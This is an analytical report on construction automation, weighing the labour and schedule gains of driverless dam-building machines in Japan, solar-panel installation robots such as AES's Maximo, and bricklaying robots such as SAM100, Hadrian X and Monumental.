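Kajima's system is called A4CSEL, pronounced "Quad Accel". According to the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture's *A4CSEL*, engineers fit ordinary construction machines with satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a control computer. At Naruse they converted 55-tonne dump trucks, bulldozers of about 21 tonnes and rollers of about 11 tonnes.

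Kajima based the machines' motions on those of skilled operators. It began its research in 2009 with rollers, which have the simplest job, then moved on to bulldozers and trucks. One of the engineers recalled in the joint venture's newsletter for local residents, 鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV (2021), that the team first measured how experienced people drove a bulldozer and reproduced it. Computers could calculate a good way to spread a heap only later. Spreading is harder than rolling because the material moves. *建設機械の自動化による次世代建設生産システムの開発*, by Kajima's 田中 (2019), describes a simulator that predicts how a heap will spread in front of the blade.

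Two other Kajima engineers, 出石 and 浜本 (2024), explain in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®による DXソリューション* how the system assigns tasks to the machines. Someone enters the working area, the thickness of the layer and the number of machines. A planning program, which Kajima developed from factory scheduling software, then tries many sequences of tasks and recombines the better ones. The program takes about ten minutes to plan a 12-hour shift with some 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. The staff check the plan in a simulation. A second program then sends the tasks to the machines, tracks which areas are free and compares progress with the plan. Each machine corrects small errors itself, for example when the ground is uneven or a truck has tipped its load slightly to one side.

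A conveyor carries the fill from the mixing plant to the top of the dam, about 800 m away. A driverless truck goes to whichever of three loading points will be ready first, then reverses up to 600 m to the waiting bulldozer. This saves time and distance because the truck never has to turn round, but a person would find it very difficult to reverse that far with every load. It is one of the few tasks where the machines use a better method than people would, rather than just needing fewer people.

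Driverless machines and people work in separate areas, and a machine stops by itself if another vehicle or a worker comes too close. In an earlier trial at Koishiwaragawa Dam in southern Japan, the machines also stopped if they lost the radio link or had too few satellites in view.

In that trial, three trucks, two bulldozers and two rollers placed 1,300 cubic metres of material in the core of the dam. The work took 55 truckloads and five hours, as planned, with two supervisors and a human driver to load the trucks. 田中 reported that speed and quality were about as good as with human drivers, so the machines saved labour but not time. They lost time when a machine or sensor failed, because they had to stop and start again from a new plan, whereas a human crew adapts and carries on.

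### The record and the size of the crew

From 2023, three controllers working in shifts ran 14 driverless machines at Naruse day and night from Kajima's test ground in Odawara, about 400 km away. 出石 and 浜本 note that the same work had also taken three controllers at the dam, so the move saved no labour. It did spare the controllers a posting to the mountains, and it could allow one team to serve several sites.

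*成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* (2023), in the trade journal 建設機械施工, reported that by August 2023 the machines had covered up to 97% of the area of a layer and had once worked for 28 hours and 20 minutes without a break. In October 2022 the joint venture set a national record for the volume placed at a dam in one month. It beat this in May 2023 with 281,000 cubic metres, of which 261,000 were CSG and the rest concrete. *美しい県土づくりＮＥＷＳ* (2025), a newsletter from neighbouring Iwate Prefecture, reported that the record before October 2022 was set in 1960, during the construction of Kurobe Dam.

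The record is weaker evidence for automation than it looks. *CSG ダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (Kajima's 石川, 高木 and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the trucks, reports that until March 2023 the company had been automating only bulldozers and rollers at Naruse, so people were still driving the trucks when the 1960 record fell. Kurobe is also a concrete arch dam, which is slower to build. A dam as wide as Naruse, built from a material that can be placed quickly and supplied by a large plant, might have broken the record even if people had driven every machine.

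Kajima's award entry, *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム*, states that one controller ran up to seven driverless trucks and did work that would take a conventional crew of 11 people. However, the conventional crew would have driven all the way to the plant, while the Naruse trucks started from the end of a conveyor. If seven human drivers could have handled the shorter trip, the conveyor saved about four people and the driverless trucks about six.

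Kajima operated the trucks this way for three and a half months in total. If that meant ten fewer people were needed at every hour of the day and night, it saved about 25,000 hours of work. If the 11 people already included more than one shift, the saving was half that or less. The site had 629 people in September 2023, according to 鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV (2023). At 170 hours a month each, they would have worked 25,000 hours in about a week.

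Across the whole system, 14 machines running day and night would need 28 drivers in two shifts or 42 in three, so using three controllers instead saves 25 to 39 people. Without the automation, the site would have needed roughly 654 to 668 people instead of 629, so the saving is 4–6% before counting the engineers who kept the system running. The ratio of three people to 14 machines applies to only a small part of the workforce, because dam builders had already mechanised earthmoving so thoroughly that few drivers remained to replace.

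### The work left to people

The areas the driverless machines missed were mostly at the edges of each layer. A roller cannot work right up against the steel forms that hold the concrete shell in place, so operators compacted that strip with vibrators mounted on excavators. The machines missed a few other spots because the satellite signal was poor. Kajima also had an operator trim the edge slopes remotely, from the same room in Odawara as the controllers.

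When visitors from 建設機械施工 came in August 2023, people were driving the trucks because the part of the dam under construction did not suit the driverless ones. A tablet in each cab still displayed the planning software's instructions on where to load and tip. The visitors also learned that staff adjusted the machines' paths by trial and error every day. A team of 15 had come to the dam in 2020 to introduce the system, as 鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV (2020) told residents. One member looked after radio and satellite positioning alone, and the team used the winter breaks to improve the software.

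Far more people worked on other tasks. They poured the concrete shell, fitted the water seals between its sections, and built the spillway and the piers of a bridge across it. In winter, crews in the gallery and a drainage tunnel injected cement grout to seal the rock. 鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV (2024) still counted 376 people in December 2024, a month after fill placement ended. Eighteen months later, with the dam at its full height, 175 people remained, some of them building the housing for a lift.

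The fill was an obvious choice for automation under the break-even rule, because the cost of developing three machines could be spread over four million cubic metres. The other jobs, such as tying steel and setting forms for the spillway, involve far smaller quantities and differ from dam to dam, so they are candidates for general AI instead.

### How much of the schedule the machines saved

In *台形 CSG ダムにおける保護コンクリート構築の合理化施工システム*, Kajima's 丹 writes that builders of this type of dam already knew how to place the fill, cemented sand and gravel (CSG), quickly, and that the critical task was setting up the forms for the concrete shell. The shell has to rise with the fill, in steps of 75 cm. A crane standing on the fill normally lifts the forms from one step to the next, and it gets in the way of the trucks. On this account, driverless bulldozers alone would have done little to speed up construction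 at Naruse.

The mixing plant's output fits this explanation. Its three lines could make 1,080 cubic metres of CSG an hour, so the record month's 261,000 cubic metres needed only about 242 of the month's 744 hours at full production. Something other than the plant must have limited the pace, such as forms, weather, inspections or the machines on the fill.

Kajima also developed narrow automation for the forms and several other jobs around the fill. The ministry's casebook lists the gains and limits the builders reported.

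| Job at Naruse | Reported gain | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the forms for the shell | Output up fivefold, crew cut to two fifths | A crane must still move the lifting machine itself |
| Sliding the forms on sloping sections | Output up threefold, crew cut to one fifth | Equipment takes time to install and remove |
| Running a tower crane remotely or automatically | Crane in use 16% more, concrete poured 5% faster | Needs a second control room and adjustment for wind |
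| Testing how well the fill is compacted | About 70% fewer testers | Works only on a smooth, rolled surface |

The machine for raising the forms may have done more for the schedule than the driverless trucks, although it attracted far less attention. A gain in one task can add much less to the finished work. For example, 16% more tower crane time produced only 5% more concrete.

Snow also slowed the project a great deal. It can lie almost 3 m deep at Naruse, and Ohi and colleagues say the season for placing fill and concrete runs from mid-April to mid-November. The driverless machines could work at night but not in winter, and machines with general AI would face the same snow. Between July 2020, when automated placing began, and November 2024, the builders placed about 130,000 cubic metres of CSG in an average working month, half as much as in the record month. At the record pace, they would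 have needed two and a half seasons instead of almost five.

The construction contract began in May 2018. In December 2024, just after the fill was complete, it was still due to end in December 2026. By June 2026 the end date had moved to March 2028, a change that 鹿島・前田・竹中土木JV (2026) reported to residents without explanation. Contract dates move for many reasons, so the delay is not evidence against the machines, but the contract is now due to end more than three years after they finished the fill.

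If ordinary crews had needed one more season for the fill, and everything after it had slipped by a year, the contract would have lasted 131 months instead of 119. Automation would then have made the project 1.1 times as fast. That estimate is generous if the forms determined the pace. If the extra season could have overlapped with the concrete work that went on until 2026, the gain might be close to zero.

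### Taking the system to other sites

In 2023 Kajima used one driverless bulldozer and one driverless roller on an earthmoving job north of Sendai. Employees of a subcontractor ran the system after a short course, whereas Kajima's own developers had run it at Naruse. One of these employees, working from Odawara, controlled both machines and directed four human-driven trucks. The site used public networks instead of a dedicated one, which saved money and preparation time. The bulldozer was the same model as at Naruse, but the roller was a different model and needed a new conversion. 出石 and 浜本 name three obstacles to wider use: the cost of converting machines, poor networks at small sites, and the lack of laws or guidelines that settle who is responsible after an accident.

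The government wants such methods to spread. The infrastructure ministry's i-Construction 2.0 policy, published in April 2024, calls for automating construction, data exchange and site management. Results at other dams in the casebook were mixed. At one in the Omoi River scheme, north of Tokyo, the contractor Taisei got driverless machines to work together, but faults in the equipment and radio links made them inefficient, and safety law kept the large dump trucks from running without drivers. The construction machinery association JCMA (2026) has since published an award entry for Taisei's control system, T-iCraft, which describes an embankment job where driverless machines did all the loading, hauling and spreading.

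Asuwagawa Dam, also in Japan, is an ordinary concrete dam. Its builders, Shimizu and Obayashi, automated a cable crane, which carries concrete across the valley in a bucket. Skilled operators were still faster and more accurate than the automated crane, and the law did not let one person watch two cranes. The builders also installed a conveyor whose belt folds into a bag to carry concrete down a steep slope without spoiling it. This different machine helped more than automating the crane operator's work, because it starts at the press of a button and moves more than twice as much concrete as the crane.

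Obayashi's other dams show that concrete is harder to automate than CSG. At the 84 m-high Kawakami Dam in Mie Prefecture, the company used remote-controlled cranes to pour concrete into sections 15 m square. Robots prepared each layer's surface for the next and raised the forms. Global Construction Review's *Contractor builds dam in Japan with robots* describes the dam as built almost entirely by robots, yet productivity had risen only about 10%, partly because people still had to monitor and guide some of the machines. An Obayashi manager hoped the methods might eventually cut building time by 30%.

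Forms were a problem at Kawakami too. 松尾 and 冨 explain in *川上ダム本体建設工事における高速施工の実施* that the pace in the more complicated parts of the dam depended on skilled form-setters, which threatened to delay the work. The builders avoided the delay by using many factory-made concrete parts, which they first fitted together in a detailed digital model. They finished the concrete in a very short time. As in data centres, moving work to a factory relieved a shortage that robots on the site had not.

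At Shin-Maruyama Dam in Gifu Prefecture, Obayashi and its partners are trying to automate the whole process, from crushing the stone to compacting the concrete. The project raises an existing dam by 20.2 m. In *自律型コンクリート打設システムに挑戦したDX実証実験*, 荒木, an engineer at the ministry's office there, describes four trials between early 2023 and late 2025.

The first trial used earth instead of concrete. When the driverless bulldozer drove straight at the top of each heap, it left the ground between the heaps uneven. Extra passes between them solved this, and the bulldozer eventually spread nine heaps evenly after a single command. In the second trial, one person managed about ten machines that worked together to dig, haul, spread and roll earth, though only four were driverless.

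The third trial dealt with the cable crane, whose bucket swings when the crane moves sideways and jumps when six cubic metres of concrete drop out of it. With satellite receivers on the crane and small corrections to its movements, the engineers reduced the swing from about 4.6 m to 0.3 m. In a test with crushed stone in place of concrete, they reduced the jump from 3 m to 0.3 m.

The fourth trial took place under real site conditions and added an excavator with large vibrators, which drive the air out of fresh concrete. An operator steered the excavator into position remotely, and it then ran through a fixed series of movements by itself. It left the required 75 cm layer only where the crane had dropped the concrete in the right spot and the excavator was already in position. The crane and excavator did not yet work together as one cycle.

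A skilled operator watches how the concrete flows and settles and decides where to vibrate next. In the year to March 2027, Obayashi plans to automate this judgement on the excavator and use the results to adjust where the crane drops the next load. This is a hard but narrow perception problem. At Yoshinosegawa Dam, the contractor Hazama Ando already uses a program that detects when concrete has been vibrated enough. Less experienced engineers using it matched the quality that veterans achieve by eye, although the time needed varied between batches of concrete.

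## Solar farms and the robots that install panels

Building a solar farm is even more repetitive than building a dam. The Darden project in California will have more than three million panels, according to its builder, Mortenson (*Darden Solar Storage*), and crews attach nearly all of them in the same way. A panel can weigh 45 kg, and crews do much of the lifting in desert heat. Several companies have built robots to do this work, and one robot finished installing its first 100 MW of panels in March 2026.

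### The tasks and their share of the labour

Large solar farms usually mount their panels on trackers. A tracker is a row of steel posts carrying a long tube, which a motor turns so that the panels follow the sun. Fresno County's *Scarlet Solar Energy Project*, an environmental review of a 400 MW farm, sets out the order of work. Crews clear a storage yard, build roads, put up a fence and level any bumps. They then hammer in steel piles about 3 m apart, fit the racks and fasten the panels. Electricians must wire everything together and test it, and the farm also needs a substation and a line to the grid.

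The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Energy Benefits* (2017) used surveys to estimate that installing and connecting a 50 MW solar plant takes 39,380 person-days. Its breakdown of this labour does not list every task separately, so the second column shows where each task most likely belongs.

| Stage | Likely tasks | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site preparation and civil works | Surveying, roads, grading, foundations | 22,150 | 56% |
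| Assembling equipment | Racks and panels | 9,550 | 24% |
| Cabling and grid connection | Wiring, substation | 6,380 | 16% |
| Commissioning | Testing | 1,300 | 3% |

Panel mounting is only part of the work in the second row. Chandra and Poulin (2024), in *Utility Scale Solar Installation Webinar 2024*, put it at up to 40% of the time it takes to install a tracker. Poulin's consultancy, Eclipse-M, films crews on site and times physical assembly separately from fetching materials. If the 40% applies to the whole row, mounting panels is about 10% of site labour.

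IRENA's numbers are probably much too high for an American farm today. IRENA allows 13,560 person-days a year for running the 50 MW plant, or more than 50 full-time jobs. The Scarlet developer expected eight permanent staff for 400 MW. IRENA's text also gives a lower figure for site preparation, 16,600 person-days, which does not fit its own total. Better data are hard to find. The American laboratory NREL set out to measure how long engineers and electricians spend on solar projects, but its *Solar Design/Install Labor Quantification* reports that the laboratory's partner could not collect the data.

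The Morrow Lake solar farm in Texas gives a rough check on these figures. ENR's *McCarthy Develops Needed Solar Workers in Texas as Apprentices* describes a 265 MW farm with more than 565,000 panels, a construction time of about a year and just over 200 workers at the peak. If 200 people had each worked 2,000 hours, the total would be 400,000 hours, or about 1,500 hours (0.75 person-years) per megawatt. IRENA's figure is about 6,300 hours per megawatt, assuming eight-hour days. CSIS assumed eight times as many person-years per megawatt as the Texas estimate, but for new power generation in general.

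### How Maximo mounts a panel

According to *Transforming solar farms* (Oitzman, 2025), the American power company AES developed the panel-installing robot Maximo, which had reached its fourth generation by December 2025. A tractor tows a six-axis industrial arm on a platform along the row. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, locate the panels, the mounts and any people nearby. The arm takes a panel out of its box and places it on the mounting tube, and a smaller arm reaches underneath to attach it.

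Finding the rack is harder outdoors than in a factory, because the light changes and the sun reflects off the glass. Robotics 24/7's *AES launches Maximo AI-enabled solar installation robot* mentions a generative AI program that reconstructs parts of an image hidden by glare. Panels and mounts also differ from one farm to the next. Nick Hegeman, Maximo's commercial chief, said in PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) that a simple change of panel could once have taken years of development. He said that data from 180,000 installations now make such changes much easier. Learned control has therefore reduced the set-up work, but only for mounting panels.

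A manager at AES told Enlit that the crew's job had become less about strenuous work and more about controlling the robot. Someone also has to drive the tractor and keep the robot supplied with panels. AES describes only the mechanical installation as automatic, so people still have to make the electrical connections.

Hegeman said one robot installs 400 to 500 panels a shift. Chris Shelton, AES's product chief, told Oitzman that a crew without a robot installs 250 to 300 a day. Maximo's crews have installed as many as 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, according to the company. Those figures imply that two or three people work with each robot, about as many as in a manual crew, so the robot speeds up the crew but replaces few workers.

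AES's case study *Maximo* reports up to 50% less time for mounting panels "on targeted scopes". AES and Amazon, which buys power from farms that use the robot, have also made broader claims. On its product page, AES promises to deploy panels in half the time and at half the cost, and Amazon writes that the robot can cut "solar installation timelines and costs" by as much as half. Only the case study's claim matches the output AES reports, because mounting can take half as long without the rest of the farm being built any faster.

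### Where the robots have worked

Maximo's main job so far has been at Bellefield in California, where AES is building 1,000 MW of solar panels and as much battery storage. Four robots together installed 1 MW, or 1,900 panels, a day. By December 2025 they were finishing about 15% of the second phase, and in March 2026 the company reached 100 MW, a total AES had projected for 2025. The four robots would need 1,000 working days, about four years, to mount every panel at Bellefield at their reported pace, so people did most of the mounting.

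The output figures all come from Maximo or AES, and AES also owns Bellefield, so no independent owner can confirm them. They are consistent with each other, since 180,000 installations at 1,900 per megawatt is about 95 MW. The scale also makes them stronger evidence than a demonstration would be. Hegeman said most robots in the field had worked alone and placed a few hundred panels, perhaps a thousand.

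Demonstrations often show larger gains. *Automated solar panel installation at grid-scale solar* (2025), a blog post, describes one in which two people with a robot installed panels three times as fast as three or four people without one. That is 4.5 to 6 times as many panels per person, compared with just under twice as many at Bellefield, although people in the demonstration still had to guide, fasten and connect each panel.

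Earlier machines also kept a person at the rack. The American company Sarcos used federal money to build a prototype that lifted panels by suction and put them roughly in place, then let a worker push each panel into line and clamp it (GlobalSpec). Xpanner's Panel Lift, which AltEnergyMag (2026) lists among July's new products, is an excavator attachment that handles the panels while the crew installs them. It automates less than Maximo, but it takes over the lifting, which is the part that injures people, and it works with a machine many contractors already have.

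More companies entered the business in 2026. The American company Terabase supplied its Terafab V2 for part of the 457 MW Tormes farm in Texas, according to *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). The farm's owner, Matrix Renewables, does not make the robot, so it could eventually provide more independent figures. Construction Owners' *Texas solar expansion continues as 457 MW project moves into construction* still expected about 450 construction jobs there. In July the Chinese company Relu Robotics announced that its nine-ton tracked robot was working at an unnamed plant in Algeria, according to *AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale PV construction* (2026). In August, Ojha's *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction* (2026) reported that the large American contractor Burns & McDonnell had partnered with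 the robot maker Gritt. In September the tracker manufacturer TrinaTracker launched a robot of its own, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (2026). A company that designs both the rack and the robot can make the rack easier for the robot to use.

### Marking the ground and driving piles

Before anyone can mount a panel, the piles have to be in the right places. A 50 MW farm may need as many as 25,000 of them, according to ASHB (2020). Civ Robotics says its small four-wheeled robot marks up to 3,000 points a day to within 8 mm. At that rate, one robot could mark the whole farm in nine working days.

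An automatic pile driver takes each pile's position from the digital plan and uses satellite positioning to move the hammer there. The American company Built Robotics sells such machines, and its *Why Solar* argues that they free skilled operators for more complex tasks and make the work faster and more accurate. EcoPortal's *Un robot automatiza una de las tareas más repetitivas de los parques* (2026) emphasises that they make the work safer because workers can stay away from the hammer.

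Crooked piles also slow down the crew fitting the rack, because most trackers need their tubes in line to within about half a degree. Some piles hit rock and stop short of the planned depth. A machine can detect this easily, but someone has to decide whether to drill, cut the pile or move it, and whether the neighbouring piles need a new design. ASHB warns that contractors often bid on incomplete soil reports, which lead to changes during construction. A better soil survey helps avoid those changes, which a better hammer can't do.

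### How much faster the whole site goes

Mounting Morrow Lake's 565,000 panels at 12 per person-hour, half Maximo's best rate, would take about 47,000 hours, or 12% of the 400,000 hours estimated above. But the site did not have its peak workforce all year. If it averaged 120 workers, the total would be 240,000 hours and mounting would be 20% of it. Doubling each mounting crew's output would save 6–10% of total hours, so the same workforce could build 1.06 to 1.11 times as fast.

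IRENA's breakdown gives a slightly smaller gain. It also allows a comparison between mounting and the other stages:

| Change | Hours saved | Pace with the same workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mounting takes half the hours | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Panel mounting needs nobody | 10% | 1.11 times |
| All assembly takes half the hours | 12% | 1.14 times |
| Site preparation and civil works take half the hours | 28% | 1.39 times |
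| Civil works and assembly both take half the hours | 40% | 1.67 times |

The third and fourth changes are hypothetical, and civil works will make up a smaller share on a flat site with large machines. Even so, the robots that get most of the attention install panels, which is one of the smaller stages. A perfect panel robot that needed no crew would reduce the total less than a modest improvement in earthworks would.

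Better racks can save as much labour as robots. North American Clean Energy's *Nevados All Terrain Tracker Finishes First in Independent Ranking of Solar Trackers* reports that Eclipse-M measured 118 hours of assembly per megawatt for the Nevados tracker and 159 to 244 for other trackers. Choosing Nevados over the slowest rival would save 126 hours per megawatt, while the Maximo robot saves about 80 at best. Nevados has given joint presentations with Eclipse-M, so the ranking is not fully independent. But pv magazine USA's *Study finds Terrasmart fixed tilt solar trackers demonstrate labor efficiency* (2025) also reports a difference between racks, though a smaller one, with 160 hours for Terrasmart's system and an average of 182 for two competitors.

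The Nevados tracker bends at each post to follow the slope of the ground, which avoids much of the grading. Chandra and Poulin quote a superintendent at the contractor MYR Group, who said his crews drove piles for it at twice the budgeted rate, with fewer people, lasers and string lines. The manufacturer chose that testimonial, but crews could plausibly work faster when the piles need less precision.

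Better panels have saved labour too. *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panels in NREL's cost estimates for large farms turned 14.5% of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and 20.6% in 2024. The same power now needs 30% less panel area, and so less steel and labour.

### From application to first power

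Construction is a fairly short part of a solar project. The solar company Arevon (2026) says most large farms take 12 to 18 months to build. Before that, the developer needs land, permits and an agreement to connect to the grid. The grid operator has to study whether existing lines can carry the new supply and what else must be built. ULE Group's *Inside the Solar Buildout* (2026), using Berkeley Lab's figures, reports that about 2,300 GW of generation and storage was waiting for a connection in the United States at the end of 2024. That is 53 times the 43.3 GW of large solar farms that the government forecast for 2026. Developers will never build many of these projects, but grid operators still have to study them.

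Darden, a 1,150 MW solar farm near Fresno, had an unusually direct route through permitting. It was the first project that California approved under a scheme that combines state permits in one process. The developer applied in November 2023. The California Energy Commission accepted the application as complete in September 2024 and, according to its *Darden Clean Energy Project* (2025), approved the project in June 2025. Mortenson expects to finish in March 2028, 52 months after the application.

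If 40 crews each mounted 275 panels a day by hand, they would need 273 working days to install Darden's three million panels. Forty robots, each mounting 475 a day, would need 158 working days, saving a little over five months. If nothing else held the project up, it would take 47 months instead of 52, making it 1.1 times as fast.

The gain would probably be smaller. Darden also needs a substation, 15 miles of high-voltage line and a switchyard that the utility will run, and mounting panels faster does not get any of these built sooner. The contractor could also match the robots' pace by hiring 69 crews instead of 40, if it could find them. For a single farm with enough money, the robot replaces extra hiring, and it shortens the schedule only if those workers are unavailable.

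Even much better machines would have a limited effect on a solar farm that waits years to start construction. If permits and the grid connection take four years and construction takes 15 months, halving the construction time makes the project 1.14 times as fast. General AI might help more in the grid operators' offices, where engineers work through a queue of connection studies, though existing general-purpose models may be able to do some of those studies.

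Reliability may be worth more to the owner than speed. Hegeman said that manual crews differ in output and take two or three months to reach full pace, while robots take weeks. That helps a developer with a fixed deadline. American projects had to start construction by 4 July 2026 to qualify for the full federal tax credit, so developers are now building many farms at once and competing for the same contractors.

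### More farms from the same workforce

If crews are the limit, the saving in hours matters more than the saving in months. Applied to all of the 43.3 GW forecast for 2026, a gain of 5–11% would let the same people build two to five more gigawatts a year. At Maximo's rate of four robot-days per megawatt, and 250 working days a year, only about 700 robots could mount every panel in that 43.3 GW.

It is less clear whether crews are the limit. McKinsey's *Build together*, an article about farms due between 2023 and 2026, estimated that solar contractors' capacity would have to almost triple to meet demand. The industry has since built at record levels without many robots, so contractors were able to expand a good deal by ordinary means. Hegeman still calls labour shortages a challenge, but he has a financial interest in that view because he sells a remedy for them.

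Robots that mount panels don't help electricians, who could remain scarce even if labourers were plentiful. Solar farms would also struggle to outbid data centres for electricians, because a delay costs them far less. A 100 MW farm that runs at a quarter of its capacity on average produces about 18,000 megawatt-hours in a month. At $30 per megawatt-hour, a month's delay costs the farm roughly $5,500 per megawatt in lost sales, about a ninetieth of the $500,000 that Bontigui and colleagues estimated for a data centre.

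Factories can take over part of the wiring. EC&M's *Solar Farm Construction Considerations* recommends cables with factory-fitted connectors, so that the site needs fewer skilled workers. Burns & McDonnell's *Solar Field Installation* describes a 51 MW site where more than 120 workers installed a ready-made cable system along with the piles, trackers, panels and underground cables. The remaining electrical work includes joining the large cables, connecting the inverters that turn the panels' current into grid current, and finding faults.

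Contractors who want to automate the other tasks currently need a different robot for each one. Each robot has its own workflow, which changes the planning, purchasing and deliveries on the site. Hegeman thinks that a contractor new to robots could not possibly take on ten suppliers at once, and he advises starting with one. The price of a robot doesn't include the work of adapting the site to it. A more general robot could reduce that work by doing several jobs under one system, though it would still need a hammer to drive piles and a strong arm to lift panels.

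## Bricklaying robots and the slow growth of construction productivity

A brick wall, like a solar farm, consists of thousands of nearly identical pieces installed the same way. Inventors patented bricklaying machines in 1899, 1904 and 1924, according to *Where are the robotic bricklayers* by Potter (2021), a structural engineer who writes about building costs. Robots can now lay bricks faster than people, but people still lay almost all of them.

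### How SAM100 and Hadrian X lay a wall

SAM100, short for Semi-Automated Mason, is a robot from the American company Construction Robotics that has worked on commercial sites since 2015. It has an arm, a conveyor belt and a mortar dispenser, and is mounted on scaffolding that rises with the wall. The arm picks up a brick, coats it with mortar and sets it in the position marked on a digital map of the wall. Sensors correct for the scaffold's movement.

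The bricklaying robot SAM needs a crew. ForConstructionPros lists a mason to operate it, a labourer to load bricks and mortar, and a second mason to install the ties that hold the brickwork to the building and clean off surplus mortar. Potter adds that SAM cannot turn corners or finish the joints, so masons lay the ends of each wall and smooth the mortar. They also occasionally tap a brick level. A technician has to be on hand as well.

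Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR, is a truck with a 32 m telescopic arm. Global Construction Review's *Hadrian bricklaying robot upgraded for US market* describes how operators load pallets of concrete blocks, which the machine unpacks and, if necessary, saws to size. The blocks travel along the arm to its tip, where the machine coats them with glue and lays them. The arm sways because it is so long, so a control system corrects for vibration in real time, according to The Robot Report. On the early projects that Potter looked at, workers installed the steel reinforcement by hand.

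### The rates, and what they mean per worker

ArchDaily's *New Construction Robot Lays Bricks 3 Times as Fast as Human Workers* reports that the first SAM robot lays 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, while a mason lays 300 to 500. But two masons and a labourer working by hand would lay 600 to 1,000. If the same three people are needed to work with SAM, they become only 1.2 to 1.3 times as productive.

Construction Robotics later claimed that an improved version of its robot could lay 350 bricks an hour, or about 3,000 a day, two to three times as many as a pair of masons. Laying 3,000 bricks at that rate would take more than eight and a half hours without stopping. The company's co-founder told ASME's *Safety and Efficiency, Brick by Brick* that the robot suits buildings with long, straight walls. Potter found that it has trouble outperforming people on short walls.

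Hadrian's rates have improved, though far less than FBR hoped. The Market Online reported that it averaged 174 blocks an hour, with a best hour of 228, on its first commercial building, in Western Australia in 2020. FBR was then aiming for 1,000 or more. In a factory test in February 2024, the next model laid 751 blocks at what FBR called an "effective" rate of 330 an hour. heise online's *Construction robot Hadrian can now lay 360 bricks per hour* reported a slightly higher rate after an upgrade, but only for simple, straight walls.

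The best evidence from a real site comes from a house in Florida, where FBR says Hadrian laid all 1,912 blocks in one shift in November 2024 with three operators. That is about 240 blocks an hour if the shift lasted eight hours. Potter estimates that an American mason lays roughly 400 blocks a day, so the same walls would take nearly five mason-days, or about seven person-days if each pair of masons has a labourer. Hadrian therefore saved about two to four person-days. A crew of five masons would also have finished the walls in a day.

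Suppose, for illustration, that the whole house takes 300 person-days. Saving four of them would let the same workforce build about 1% faster.

The machine is also expensive. In 2026 a builder in New South Wales signed a non-binding memorandum about buying a Hadrian for A$7.8 million. If a person-day costs A$1,000 and the Florida saving is typical, the robot would have to build the walls of 1,900 to 4,300 houses to recover its price. At one house every working day, that would take seven to seventeen years, excluding repair costs. The machine would be worth more to a builder who cannot find masons.

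### How widely builders use them in 2026

SAM's most prominent job was a $52 million US Navy barracks in Illinois, due for completion in October 2020, where it worked alongside a lifting aid called MULE (Building Design+Construction described both machines). SAM is unlikely to be in wide use. Potter writes that a book about its development ends with the company struggling to find buyers, and that by 2021 the company's website featured MULE more prominently. BuiltWorlds' *About Construction Robotics*, an undated directory entry, still lists both products but says the company has at most ten employees.

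MULE takes the weight of a heavy block while a mason guides it into place. It automates much less than SAM and seems to have sold much better. Fortune (2019) reported that the bricklayers' union was also more receptive to MULE than to SAM.

Hadrian has hardly any commercial work. The American homebuilder PulteGroup tried it on a house in Florida in February 2025 and said the house was one of only ten the system had built in the United States. CRH Ventures, part of a large building-materials group, had paid FBR US$2 million for the American demonstrations and held an option on a joint venture. FBR says CRH Ventures let the option expire in February 2025.

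A year later, FBR's *2026 Strategic Milestones and Path to Commercial Scalability* (2026) set a target of paid wall-building for at least 20 homes by the end of the year. FBR's *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) shows revenue of A$551,558 for the six months to December 2025, nearly all of it from selling surplus trucks and the rest from a shipbuilding robot for Samsung. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026) shows the same revenue for the full year to June, so it recorded no additional revenue in the second half. The company had A$27,814 in cash, and paid wall-building was still a plan. By late November, InvestSMART put FBR's market value at about A$7 million, less than the price of one Hadrian.

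The Dutch company Monumental is doing better. Bricks & Bytes' *The Bricklaying Robot That Raised $32M and Built 100 Houses* reports that by July 2026 its robots had laid the brickwork of more than 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain, nearly half of them in the previous three months. One machine brings bricks, another brings mortar, and a third lays both with two small cranes. All three fit through a doorway. Contractors pay Monumental for each finished wall instead of buying the machines. The price is about the same as a human crew's, and contractors can switch back to human bricklayers whenever they like.

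Monumental's founders expected to compete on price, but customers said they could not get bricklayers at any price. British builders say they need about 20,000 more bricklayers, while only around 1,990 people completed a bricklaying apprenticeship in 2024. The company has not published its robots' speed, reliability or profit per wall, so its prices may depend on investors' money. At its latest pace, it would build the walls of about 200 homes a year, a tiny fraction of the British government's target of 1.5 million homes.

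### Why a faster machine may not shorten the job

Potter thinks mortar is a large part of why bricklaying is hard to automate. It gets thicker or thinner as people work it, it varies from batch to batch, and a brick set on it may need adjusting, so a bricklaying machine needs feedback that a nail gun doesn't. Potter also cites the weight of the blocks, which requires big machines, and contractors' fear of anything that might disrupt a job.

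Later experience supports some of this. Hadrian uses glue instead of mortar and still has few customers, so mortar cannot be its main obstacle. Its size and price fit Potter's point about weight better. Monumental's robots handle real mortar, which suggests that cameras and better software have eased that problem. The company also takes responsibility for the finished wall, which reduces the risk for contractors. But FBR also offers walls as a service, so pricing alone does not explain the difference. Potter wrote that robot masonry might become attractive if the machines got smaller and coped better with corners and joints, and Monumental has at least made them smaller.

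A faster bricklaying robot shortens a project only if the wall is on the critical path. In the United States, brick is mostly decoration on the outside of a frame that already stands. Once the frame is weathertight, electricians and plasterers can work inside while masons finish the outside, so a faster SAM would not make the building open sooner. Block walls like those in Florida hold up the roof, so building them faster can shorten the project, but the saving is small. Under FBR's own plan, automated "Hadrian Homes" would go from groundworks to completion in under 100 days. If the rest of the work took 99 days, cutting wall-building from five days to one would reduce the total from 104 days to 100.

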